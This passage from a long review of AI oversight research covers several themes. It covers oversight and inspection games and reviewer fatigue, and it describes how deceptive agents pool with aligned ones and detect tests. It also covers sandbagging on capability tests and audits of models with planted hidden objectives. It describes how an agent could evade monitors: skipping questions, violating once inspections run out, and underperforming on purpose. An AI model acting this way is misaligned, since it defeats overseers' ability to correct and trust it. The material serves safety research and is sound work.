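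So in one round, the theorem covers only an agent that values a correction exactly as much as the human does and saves no more by not asking than the human saves. Suppose a correction is worth 10 to both, the human oversees half the time, and asking costs the agent 6 and the human nothing. By not asking, the agent saves 6 and loses an expected 5, so it gains 1, while the human loses an expected 5. This breaks the second condition, because the agent saves 6 and the human saves nothing. An agent with a bad target breaks the first condition, because a correction that helps the human hurts the agent.

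Overman and Bayati also describe a version in which the players have different rewards and the human can correct the agent only by shutting it down. For this version, they assume that the human values the proposed action at least as highly as the agent does. This excludes the case an overseer worries about most, in which the agent wants to do something the human would hate. The potential is even more restrictive in a single round, because shutdown is worth 0 to both players, so they must value the action equally.

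### A shared reward

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the two players the same reward:

R = −λ·[an unsafe action goes ahead] − c_ask·[the agent asks] − c_over·[the human oversees]

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The players' common value is itself the potential, so both remainders are zero. The theorem then becomes trivial, because anything that raises one player's value raises the other's.

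A shared reward still doesn't guarantee safety. The table shows the reward for a single unsafe proposal, using the values from Overman and Bayati's first experiment (λ = 50 and both costs at 0.1).

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The outcome is by far the best when the agent asks and the human oversees. But it is also a Nash equilibrium for the agent to play and the human to trust, since asking is wasted if the human always trusts, and so is the human's attention if the agent never asks. Leonardos and colleagues prove that players who each improve their own policy by gradient steps will get close to some equilibrium of a Markov potential game, though it may not be the best one.

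Which equilibrium the players reach therefore depends on where they start. In this table, asking is worthwhile for the agent if the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time, so players who begin by choosing at random should find the good equilibrium easily. But if the human has stopped overseeing altogether, the agent has no reason to ask.

Overman and Bayati prove that a safe equilibrium with minimal oversight exists, provided that some pair of policies is completely safe. They choose a safe pair with the lowest expected discounted cost of asking and overseeing. Neither player can lower that cost by changing only its own policy without making a violation possible. This follows almost immediately from choosing the minimum, and it doesn't show that learning will find that pair.

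They also calculate how large λ must be for the best policies to be safe without a separate rule against violations. If every unsafe pair of policies causes a violation with probability at least η, their condition is

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

With γ = 0.99 and the costs above, λ = 50 is enough only if η is above 0.4. In the proof, a violation incurs the full penalty λ whenever it happens, but discounting would reduce the penalty at step 100 to about 0.37λ, so the true threshold can be higher.

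### How loose the bounds are

Oversight may also make the agent worse at its task. Suppose that each correction costs at most ε in expected task reward, compared with letting the base policy carry on. The total loss is then at most

ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.3, the bound is 30, which guarantees very little in a task where reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. The bound is loose because it allows for a correction at every step, forever. If the human corrects the agent only three times, the same argument limits the loss to 0.9. Neither figure applies to shutdowns unless the loss from shutting down is at most ε.

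Another bound covers rewards that are almost shared. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, a switch from asking to playing that benefits the agent can lower the human's value by at most

4κ / (1 − γ)

In one experiment, Overman and Bayati gave the players private costs of up to 0.5 per step. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the permitted loss is 200, or four times the penalty for a violation. An agent could stop asking, cause a violation that the human would have prevented, and remain well within the guarantee. Small differences in reward add up over a long run, so the players' rewards must be very close for the guarantee to be useful.

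### Lava and smart locks

The first experiment uses a 10 by 12 grid of dirt paths and grass. Overman and Bayati trained a base policy to reach a goal, then put lava at three points on the paths it uses. Without intervention, this policy walks through all three. They trained one policy to choose between playing and asking and another to choose between trusting and overseeing. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so each correction was a random safe move.

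The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both players began by intervening at about half of all steps and ended at 28.2%. They also reached zero violations when their private costs differed, at 0.05 per question for the agent and 0.5 per intervention for the human. In that case the agent asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, so some questions had no effect. Zero violations is much better than the slack of 200 would guarantee. But the players learned where the lava was by running into it on the same map, so learning to avoid real hazards this way would require a simulator that already contained those hazards.

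The 2025 workshop version of *The Oversight Game* used only a gridworld. The version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 adds 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for AI assistants with tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to let everyone invited to tonight's party through a smart lock, but doesn't specify which emails count as invitations or when access should end.

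Overman and Bayati used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn each scenario into a small decision process, usually with 7 to 10 states, two or three of them risky. In a risky state, harm is likely unless the agent asks and the human oversees. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 3. Copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the human, and each copy was fine-tuned separately on the shared reward. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

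| | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% |
| Human player oversees at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% |
| Agent asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Human player oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |

If the two models chose independently, about 28% of risky steps would have lacked protection early on and 0.8% after training. The chance of harm at an unprotected risky step was between 70% and 95%, so after training a violation would occur at fewer than 1% of risky steps. On 30 scenarios held back for testing, the average reward rose from nearly −20 to 8.4.

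For the party scenario, Overman and Bayati also calculated the expected reward of simpler strategies. They got −32 for never asking, about −18 for always asking, and about 21 for asking only at the two risky steps. The last figure seems to include a penalty of 3 for each joint intervention, whereas the figure for always asking includes a penalty of 6. With a penalty of 6, the expected reward for selective asking falls to about 10.5, which is still clearly the best of the three.

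The change was largest at safe steps, where the models learned to leave each other alone. They already intervened at most risky steps, which is unsurprising, because their prompts told them to intervene when a task was ambiguous and because the descriptions of risky steps stated what was missing. For example, the description of the step where the assistant sets the guests' access includes the fact that the user gave no end time.

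The simulated human was also unusually easy to work with. It had the same base model as the agent and was given the same description, so the two would tend to notice the same problems. It never tired, and when it answered a question, the step was always safe. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

### An agent that does not ask

Even a human who oversees at every step of this game can't override an agent that plays instead of asking, so the agent controls whether the human can switch it off. The theorem gives no guarantee if the agent has a target of its own, because the two players' values then no longer share a potential.

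Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as a specification for designers to meet, not as a description of existing agents. The base policy may have any objective, and designers don't need to know what it is. They train a separate layer to decide whether to ask, using a reward they write themselves. Overman and Bayati present the method as a complement to techniques that assume the agent is an adversary.

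This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the theorem assumes its conclusion, but it creates other difficulties. Training a layer on a shared reward doesn't ensure that the layer pursues that reward in new situations, as the maze runner that went for the gem showed. The designers also have to specify which actions are unsafe in each state. If they could do that completely, a monitor could block those actions without asking anyone. The layer is useful to the extent that it learns from cases where the designers know which actions are unsafe and then asks in cases where they don't. The 30 held-out scenarios, which come from the same benchmark, are a first test of this.

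### Attention that runs out

A practical reason for the model in *The Oversight Game*, according to the paper's plain-language summary, is that people stop giving useful answers if an AI asks too often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this problem approval fatigue, in which users approve one prompt after another and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. But the game has a fixed penalty for each question, and the quality of the answers doesn't fall as the number of questions grows.

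Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable as reviews accumulate. The reviewer checks the first C actions perfectly, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further action, to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action after 45 reviews and a 20% chance after 65. Turan applies this model to 125 actions by coding agents. An automatic guard scores the risk of each action and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer.

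| Reviewer's capacity C | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for review is worse than sending about two thirds of them. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The miss rates are high partly because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous or needed approval, far more than in ordinary work.

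An attacker can also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the same simulation with C = 25, if the guard sends 88% of harmless actions for review, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If the guard sends 26%, the attacker needs about 100 before the attack has any chance of success.

A Markov game could include this effect if the state recorded how many questions the human had recently answered. Each question would then make later answers less reliable, so an agent that shares the human's reward would have a reason to save its questions for the steps that matter most.

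*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share the attention of one human, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks a piece of information. It can ask the human for it, search old records, or do work that doesn't depend on it.

Searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 25%, the second with probability 17% if the first fails, and the third with probability 10% if both fail. An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking the human earlier, because the human can answer while it works.

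They prove that a rule that scores each agent's question separately cannot always pick the best one to answer first. Their own method calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules. The right value of c_ask in the Oversight Game therefore depends on which other agents are waiting. However, the agents in these cases lack only information, and the human always answers correctly.

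### Questions as warnings

In the Oversight Game, both players see the same state. Tong's 2026 version gives each of them private information, as in the earlier example of the warehouse robot and the collapsing shelf, where the robot knows about the hazard but not how much the operator would mind it. Each round brings a new task that doesn't depend on the robot's earlier actions, a setup called a contextual bandit. This simplification allows exact results for a single round.

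Let q be the operator's probability that the action is hazardous, and b the robot's probability that the operator would want a hazardous action stopped. The action is worth G to such an operator if it is safe and −H if it is hazardous. Two thresholds matter:

b\* = c_ask / (H − c_over)

q\* = (G + c_over) / (G + H)

If the operator understands a question as a warning, a robot that sees a hazard should ask whenever b > b\*, whatever the operator believed beforehand. If the operator treats the question as uninformative, asking helps only if q > q\* as well, because otherwise the operator lets the action go ahead. Tong's main result is that these rules differ when b > b\* but q ≤ q\*. The robot then goes ahead without asking, even though it knows that the action will do harm and that stopping it would justify asking.

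With the earlier warehouse figures (G = 430, H = 840, c_ask = 100) and free overseeing, b\* is about 12% and q\* is about 34%. If b = 50% and q = 30%, the pair is just inside the gap. They would gain an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per round by treating questions as warnings.

The gap can close over repeated rounds if the hazard persists, because the operator learns from what happens. In the warehouse, one round with a damaged shelf is enough. A dropped item or a toppled stack shows that the shelf is damaged. The only other possible result is an uneventful pick that leaves the load unstable, which is twice as likely with a damaged shelf as with a sound one, so it raises q from 30% to 46%, already above q\*. However, if the shelf is damaged, there is a 70% chance that the operator learns this from a toppled stack.

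Tong also considers a robot that asks in order to change the operator's beliefs, but whose question the operator takes into account only from the next round. If b > b\*/γ, this is better than never asking. In the warehouse it would waste 100, because the first accident happens anyway and the operator learns as much from it as from the question.

An operator who responds to the warning in the same round avoids the accident, but responding is worthwhile only if the robot rarely asks about safe actions. Suppose the robot asks about every hazardous action and a fraction x of the safe ones. After a question, the probability of a hazard is q / (q + (1 − q)x), and the operator should stop the action only if this exceeds q\*. If 1% of actions are hazardous, x has to stay below about 2%. Above that, the operator is better off approving everything, even if they never get tired.

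## Agents whose interests conflict with the overseer's

*The Oversight Game* assumes that the agent and the human want nearly the same thing. An agent with a bad target gains from what the overseer wants to prevent, so it will behave well only when that serves its target. Game theorists have studied this kind of conflict since the 1960s, starting with arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

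Inspection games differ from ordinary quality control because the inspected party chooses its violations strategically, as Avenhaus and Krieger explain in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020). It can wait until the inspector has left, for example, whereas a machine's faults don't depend on when it is inspected.

### The inspection game

The simplest version has one round. The agent either complies with the overseer's rules or violates them, and at the same time the overseer decides whether to inspect. If the agent violates the rules and the overseer doesn't inspect, the agent gains b and the overseer loses L. Inspecting reduces the overseer's payoff by c. It always catches a violation in time to prevent the loss of L, and the agent then incurs a penalty p. Each cell of the table gives the agent's payoff and then the overseer's.

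| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 0, −c | 0, 0 |
| Agent violates | −p, −c | b, −L |

If the overseer loses less from inspecting than from a violation (c < L), no pair of fixed choices is stable. An agent that expects an inspection complies, so inspecting it is a waste. If the overseer stops inspecting, the agent commits a violation, and the overseer wants to inspect again. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at random.

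Let x be the probability of an inspection. Complying is worth 0 to the agent and violating is worth (1 − x)b − xp. The agent is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, so

x = b / (b + p)

Let y be the probability of a violation. Inspecting costs the overseer c, and not inspecting costs it yL on average. These must also be equal, so

y = c / L

With b = 1, p = 4, c = 1 and L = 50, the overseer inspects in 20% of rounds and the agent violates in 2%. The overseer's average loss is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 50 = 1, the same as if it inspected every round.

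The agent may keep its gain even when the overseer catches it, for instance because it has already copied some data. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses payoffs of this kind, which change the inspection rate to b/p, or 25% in the example. The paper also notes that the equilibrium assumes perfectly rational players who randomise on purpose.

### Why harsher penalties don't reduce violations

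Each side has to randomise at the rate that leaves the other indifferent, so the inspection rate depends only on the agent's payoffs and the violation rate only on the overseer's. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the overseer inspects half as often, in 10% of rounds, and the agent still violates in 2%. The share of rounds with an unnoticed violation rises slightly, from 1.6% to 1.8%, and the overseer's average loss is still 1. By contrast, halving the resources each inspection takes halves both the violation rate and the overseer's loss. In this model, an overseer should therefore invest in detection that takes fewer resources rather than in harsher punishment.

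Better detection also reduces violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds a probability λ that an inspection catches a violation. The equilibrium inspection rate becomes b/(λ(b + p)), and the violation rate becomes c/(λL). In the example, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 doubles these rates to 40% and 4%, and if λ is below 20%, the agent violates even when the overseer inspects every round.

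*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to two language models that train together. A solver writes a program or declines to answer, and an auditor may write a test meant to expose a bug. In the basic model, the solver gets an extra reward Ω for a bad answer, and the equilibrium audit rate is Ω divided by the difference in reward between passing and failing an audit. A harsher penalty increases that difference and so lowers the audit rate. Models that learn gradually need not settle at this equilibrium.

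The proposed remedy is to keep changing the rewards during training. When a controller chose among eight sets of rewards, the share of samples in which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, but it stayed near 60% when the rewards were fixed. On a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the share of wrong programs was 57%, compared with 84% for one of the fixed schemes, but the solver declined far more tasks and solved fewer overall. Each method had only one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

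### Committing to an inspection rate

An overseer can do much better if it announces its inspection rate and keeps to it. Michael Maschler analysed this "inspector leadership" in 1966, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends his analysis.

Suppose the overseer in the example commits to inspecting 21% of rounds. Violating is then worth 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05, so the agent complies. The overseer pays an average of 0.21 per round instead of losing 1. (In the formal solution the rate is exactly 20%, and the agent complies although it is indifferent, since the overseer could always break the tie by inspecting slightly more.)

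Under commitment, higher penalties help the overseer again. The overseer's cost is now bc/(b + p), so raising the penalty from 4 to 9 cuts it from 0.2 to 0.1, and no violations occur.

Every inspection of a compliant agent looks like a waste, so the overseer is tempted to inspect less. If it does, it is back in the original game. Maschler's inspector therefore uses a "roulette wheel", a random device whose probabilities the other side can verify. The overseer of an AI agent could use software that picks runs at random and sends them for review, so that nobody can skip an inspection to save money.

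The right inspection rate also differs between tasks. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, 2026) proposes treating AI oversight as a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to an allocation of limited resources and an attacker responds. In the example, a task on which the agent could gain 4 instead of 1 needs an inspection rate of 50%. A uniform rate of 35% would be wasteful on tasks where the agent could gain 1 and too low on tasks where it could gain 4.

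False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalize agents that comply. If an inspection wrongly finds a violation with probability α, the overseer must inspect at a rate of at least b/(b + p − αp) to deter violations, which is 25% in the example when α is 25%. The textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) notes that both sides want to avoid false alarms, so their interests don't conflict completely. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) argues that announcing the inspection procedure can still induce compliance under reasonable assumptions.

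### When inspections run out

A fixed number of inspections is riskier than a fixed rate if the agent can count them. Suppose the overseer has one inspection for two periods, and the agent can see whether the overseer has used it. A successful violation is worth 1 to the agent, and getting caught is worth −1. In von Stengel's solution, the overseer inspects the first period with probability 1/3. Violating at once is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to the agent. Waiting is worth the same, because there is a 1/3 chance that the overseer will have used its inspection, leaving the second period unchecked.

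If the overseer commits to this plan, the agent complies while an inspection remains and violates once none is left. The overseer sees only compliance when it inspects, but the agent still violates successfully a third of the time. If the overseer could hide whether it had inspected, an even chance of inspection in each period would reduce the value of violating to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

If penalties are proportional to gains, the best inspection rate doesn't depend on how many violations the agent plans or has already got away with. An overseer can therefore use that rate without knowing what the agent did between inspections.

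### Agents that imitate a good one

An overseer usually doesn't know whether the agent's interests conflict with its own. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) distinguishes two forms of scheming. An agent can hide its actions, as in the inspection game, or manipulate the overseer's beliefs about what type of agent it is.

The signalling game is a standard model of hidden types, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adapts it to AI shutdown. The sender's type is drawn at random, and only the sender learns it. The sender then chooses a message, and the receiver sees it and chooses an action. In oversight, the agent is the sender, the overseer is the receiver, and the agent's behaviour is the message.

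Let q be the overseer's initial probability that the agent has a bad target, and D the behaviour it observes. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(bad | D) = q × P(D | bad) / [q × P(D | bad) + (1 − q) × P(D | good)]

If an agent with a bad target behaves exactly as a good one would, P(D | bad) equals P(D | good), so the two cancel and the probability that the agent is bad stays at q. Game theorists call this pooling. If q is 5%, the probability is still 5% after a thousand flawless tasks. An overseer that stops agents above a threshold of 1% should stop this one at the start, and one with a threshold of 10% will let it run until the end.

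*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it never writes insecure code in the tests, uses it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

- If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time regardless of the situation, it passes with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. After a clean set of tests, the probability of misalignment falls from 50% to about 0.004%.
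- If it plans ahead and recognises every test, it passes for certain, and the probability stays at 50%.
- If it plans ahead but can't tell tests from real use, it has to choose one rate of insecure code for both. Suppose it gains 1 for each insecure program in real use and nothing otherwise. Its best rate is 1 in 1,001, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. A pass then lowers the probability of misalignment to about 27%.

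In the last case, an assistant that passes the tests writes about 10 insecure programs in real use, instead of the 10,000 it would have written without tests. Realistic tests can therefore limit the harm even from agents they fail to detect.

Between these extremes, an agent may occasionally see an unmistakable sign of whether it is in a test or in real use. If real use often contains such signs, a misaligned agent can behave well until it sees one. It then passes any number of tests, so the overseer would do better to remove the signs than to add tests. If the signs appear mainly in tests, their absence suggests real use, and the agent may misbehave in a test that lacks them.

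### When imitation costs too much

Behaviour reveals the agent's type if imitating a good agent costs a bad one more than it gains. Game theorists call this separation. Suppose the overseer checks the agent for n rounds. Let k be what each round of good behaviour costs a bad agent, G what it expects to gain by waiting until the checks end, and g what it could gain by acting now, before the overseer stops it. It reveals itself at once if

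g + nk > G

In the earlier toy example of deceptive alignment, the agent gains one visit by going to corner B at once (g = 1) and three by waiting until training ends (G = 3). Going to A has no downside for it beyond the missed visit (k = 0), so it imitates. If the trainers could intervene after every run, waiting would also gain it only one visit. Even a small chance of the experiment ending early would then make it go to B immediately, though the overseer would still have to tolerate that first visit.

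Raising k also works, provided that good agents don't bear the same loss. Limiting detours does this in goal recognition, where an agent that runs out of spare moves has to reveal its goal. In the coding example, suppose the assistant can't recognise tests and loses as much from each secure program it writes as it gains from each insecure one. It then benefits from deployment only if more than half its programs are insecure, and an assistant that writes insecure programs that often has practically no chance of passing 1,000 tests.

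If the agent instead gains even 0.1% as much from secure programs as from insecure ones, its best policy is never to write insecure code. Testing can't identify such an agent, but the agent does no harm as long as it can't tell real use from testing.

Agents can also hide their abilities. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies agents that can understate their capabilities but not overstate them. In one of its models, an AI chooses an action, such as an amount to spend, between 0 and its maximum ability. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the AI wants to exceed it by some amount, called its bias. The overseer sets a spending cap based on the AI's score on a capability test. An overseer who knew the bias would set the cap at 1 minus the bias, or at the AI's maximum if that is lower.

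Suppose a weak AI can spend up to 0.6 and has a bias of 0.1, while a strong one can spend up to 1 and has a bias of 0.5. The best caps would be 0.6 and 0.5, but the strong AI could deliberately fail a capability test to get the looser cap. If the biases are swapped, the best caps are 0.5 for the weak AI and 0.9 for the strong one, and the weak AI can't pass the test to get the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing is as good as knowing each AI's type if bias falls as capability rises, but no better than one cap for everyone if bias rises with capability. This is discouraging for policies that limit more capable models more tightly, because the models that most need the limits have the most reason to underperform on tests.

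### Whether the assumptions fit AI agents

These models don't require an AI to have conscious desires. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. But deterrence only works if the agent has something to lose.

AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, so it is unclear how fines or confinement could deter them. Shutdown is a penalty only if it takes away something the agent would have had by complying. If an agent places no value on either complying or being shut down, then p = 0, and the required inspection rate b/(b + p) is 100%. An agent that expects chances to violate later does have something to lose, but this gives it only a reason to comply until a better opportunity arises. Designers could make agents value their continued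 operation, but *Governing AI Agents* warns that such agents might resist shutdown.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an incentive as a training signal that makes some behaviour more likely, whatever the agent values. This definition is reasonable during training, when a penalty changes the network directly, but such incentives offer much less protection against a deployed agent whose weights no longer change.

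Commitment also works only if the agent knows the inspection rate. If the overseer inspects 20% of rounds but the agent believes the rate is 10%, the agent violates every time, and the overseer's average loss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 50 = 40.2. The same happens if the overseer estimates the agent's penalty at 4 when it is really 2, because deterring the agent then requires a rate of 33%. Inspecting 40% of rounds would prevent both failures with an average loss of only 0.4, so an overseer that is unsure of the agent's payoffs should inspect far more often than its best estimate suggests.

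If the agent can tell which runs the overseer will inspect, the inspection rate for the others is effectively zero. Bergemann and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5 can distinguish evaluations from real use when asked, although it rarely mentions this in more realistic tests.

The equilibrium without commitment also includes some violations. If an unnoticed violation occurs in 1.6% of rounds, the chance of at least one in 100 rounds is 80%. A railway can tolerate that rate of fare dodging, but no overseer can tolerate it if a single violation is irreversible. Under the formula y = c/L, violations become less frequent as the loss grows, but only because the agent expects the overseer to respond to the higher stakes.

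An agent that could achieve its whole target with one violation may also have a very large b. With b = 396 and p = 4, the overseer has to inspect 99% of rounds. The inspection rate then matters less than whether each inspection finds the violation before it becomes irreversible. Nuclear safeguards aim to deter states "by the risk of early detection", so Avenhaus and Krieger include models in which the payoffs depend on how long a violation goes undetected, or on whether the inspector finds it before a critical time.

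## How oversight methods are benchmarked now

Several groups of researchers now measure whether inspections find violations in time. A benchmark needs cases with a known right answer, called the ground truth. For oversight, that answer could be the agent's target, the step at which the agent went wrong, or the intervention that would have helped. Existing benchmarks differ mainly in which of these they use.

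### Auditing games

Colognese proposed testing interpretability methods, which read a model's internals, through auditing games. A blue team claims its method can do something specific, such as detect a model's objective. A red team builds models and sets a pass-or-fail test. A judge makes sure the blue team passes by using its method and not by exploiting a quirk of the test. If the blue team passes, the red team sets a harder test.

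In one of these games, the red team trains several networks to seek different objects in a maze, and the blue team has to work out which object each network seeks. In a chess version, the red team trains one network to capture the king and another to capture the queen. These goals overlap, so a method that reads objectives only roughly would confuse them. To test whether a method can detect how far ahead an agent's objective extends, the red team could also train one network to collect objects for as long as it runs, and another to collect them until a certain time and then move at random.

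The judge is necessary because the blue team can often find the answer from behaviour alone. For example, the blue team only has to watch a few games to tell a network that plays chess well from one that makes random legal moves. It would pass the test without showing that its method works, and the method might then fail on a deceptive model, whose behaviour is uninformative.

Colognese also identified a basic difficulty with the proposal. To test a detector of some internal property, the red team needs one model that has the property and another that lacks it. But it cannot be sure which is which without the kind of detector the game is supposed to test.

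A network's behaviour is partial evidence of its properties. A network that wins at chess is probably optimising, that is, searching for moves that lead to a win. It is harder to certify that a network is *not* optimising, because one that plays random moves might still optimise internally. Objectives are also hard to certify. The red team knows what it rewarded, but a network can learn something else, as the maze runner that went for the gem did. Colognese suggests that the red team could train new models to imitate ones already known to have the property. However, someone must first certify the originals, and an imitation might produce the same behaviour in a different way.

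### Audits of planted behaviours

Later auditing games train a behaviour into a language model and check auditors' findings against it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

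Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the same game repeatedly and solved it in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

One model is a narrow test, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and criticising AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with invented documents describing the model behaving that way. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

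The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tools had 16 runs. The table shows some of the 13 configurations.

| What the auditor could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
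| Chat and 50 ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a change to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and many responses whose opening words a helper model chose | 51.6% |
| Chat and many messages that the target model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools all used a second model to write many varied inputs. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because the auditor neglected them. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text tool without the second model, the auditor never used the tool. Other tools distracted the auditor. The "honesty" change, for example, often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

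Tools that read or alter activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviours from documents and had the milder training against confessing them. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On one such model, which criticised AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with a tool that answers questions about activations. But on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing them, the auditor did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone.

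Allowing ten guesses makes this score generous. More importantly for an overseer, every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the score never penalises an auditor for suspecting every model.

### Harmless models in the test

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both harmless models and models that sandbag, meaning they hide their abilities in an evaluation. The red team trained the sandbagging models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The ground truth is unusually reliable because the red team can show that a model has the ability by supplying the password and measuring the improvement, which had to be at least 10 percentage points. The harmless models performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were intended to cause false alarms.

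To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, give every harmless one at most 50%, and support its accusations with clear evidence. The final game had two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. It correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and accused all three harmless ones.

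In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, when random guessing would average 2.5. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, so it is a promising way to remove sandbagging. It was less reliable for detection because it sometimes improved harmless models too. With one blue team and so few models, error rates can't be estimated from the game for any of these methods.

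Audits work much better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage, and did not accuse either of two harmless models.

### How far results on planted behaviours carry over

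How a model acquires a behaviour strongly affects how easy the behaviour is to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that show the same planted quirk about equally strongly but learned it through different training methods. The quirk was still much easier to detect with interpretability tools in some models than in others. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases planted in medical models and found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When the agent had no access to the models' internals, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the bias was explicit in the model's outputs. A high score can therefore reflect how often the bias is made explicit rather than the auditor's skill.

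Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour instead of planting it, and found its causes by experiment. For example, a model misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 out of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 out of 30. The ground truth is the measured effect of such an edit, so nobody has to know what goes on inside the model.

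They then gave an AI agent the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including the natural language autoencoders described earlier, did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. The edited feature and the behaviour usually both appeared in the tools' output, but almost never with a statement that one caused the other. The autoencoders' output included such a statement for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

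This is a reason to be cautious about results from planted behaviours, but it doesn't show that the tools would fail to find a bad target. Many of the planted behaviours were small errors with local causes, whereas an agent would have to use information about its target throughout a task.

Planting also doesn't fully solve Colognese's difficulty. The red team knows which behaviour it trained, and tests can confirm that the model shows that behaviour, but not that the model represents a goal. One of the AuditBench models becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation continues, which could easily be a habit that serves no goal. Another is supposed to *want* users to become attached to it, but tests still check only whether it behaves that way.

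### Judging answers

Some oversight concerns answers instead of actions. In scalable oversight, a person or a weaker model judges claims by a stronger AI, perhaps with the help of a debate between two AIs arguing for opposite answers. Earlier experiments scored such methods by how often the judge reached the right answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) shows why this score is misleading.

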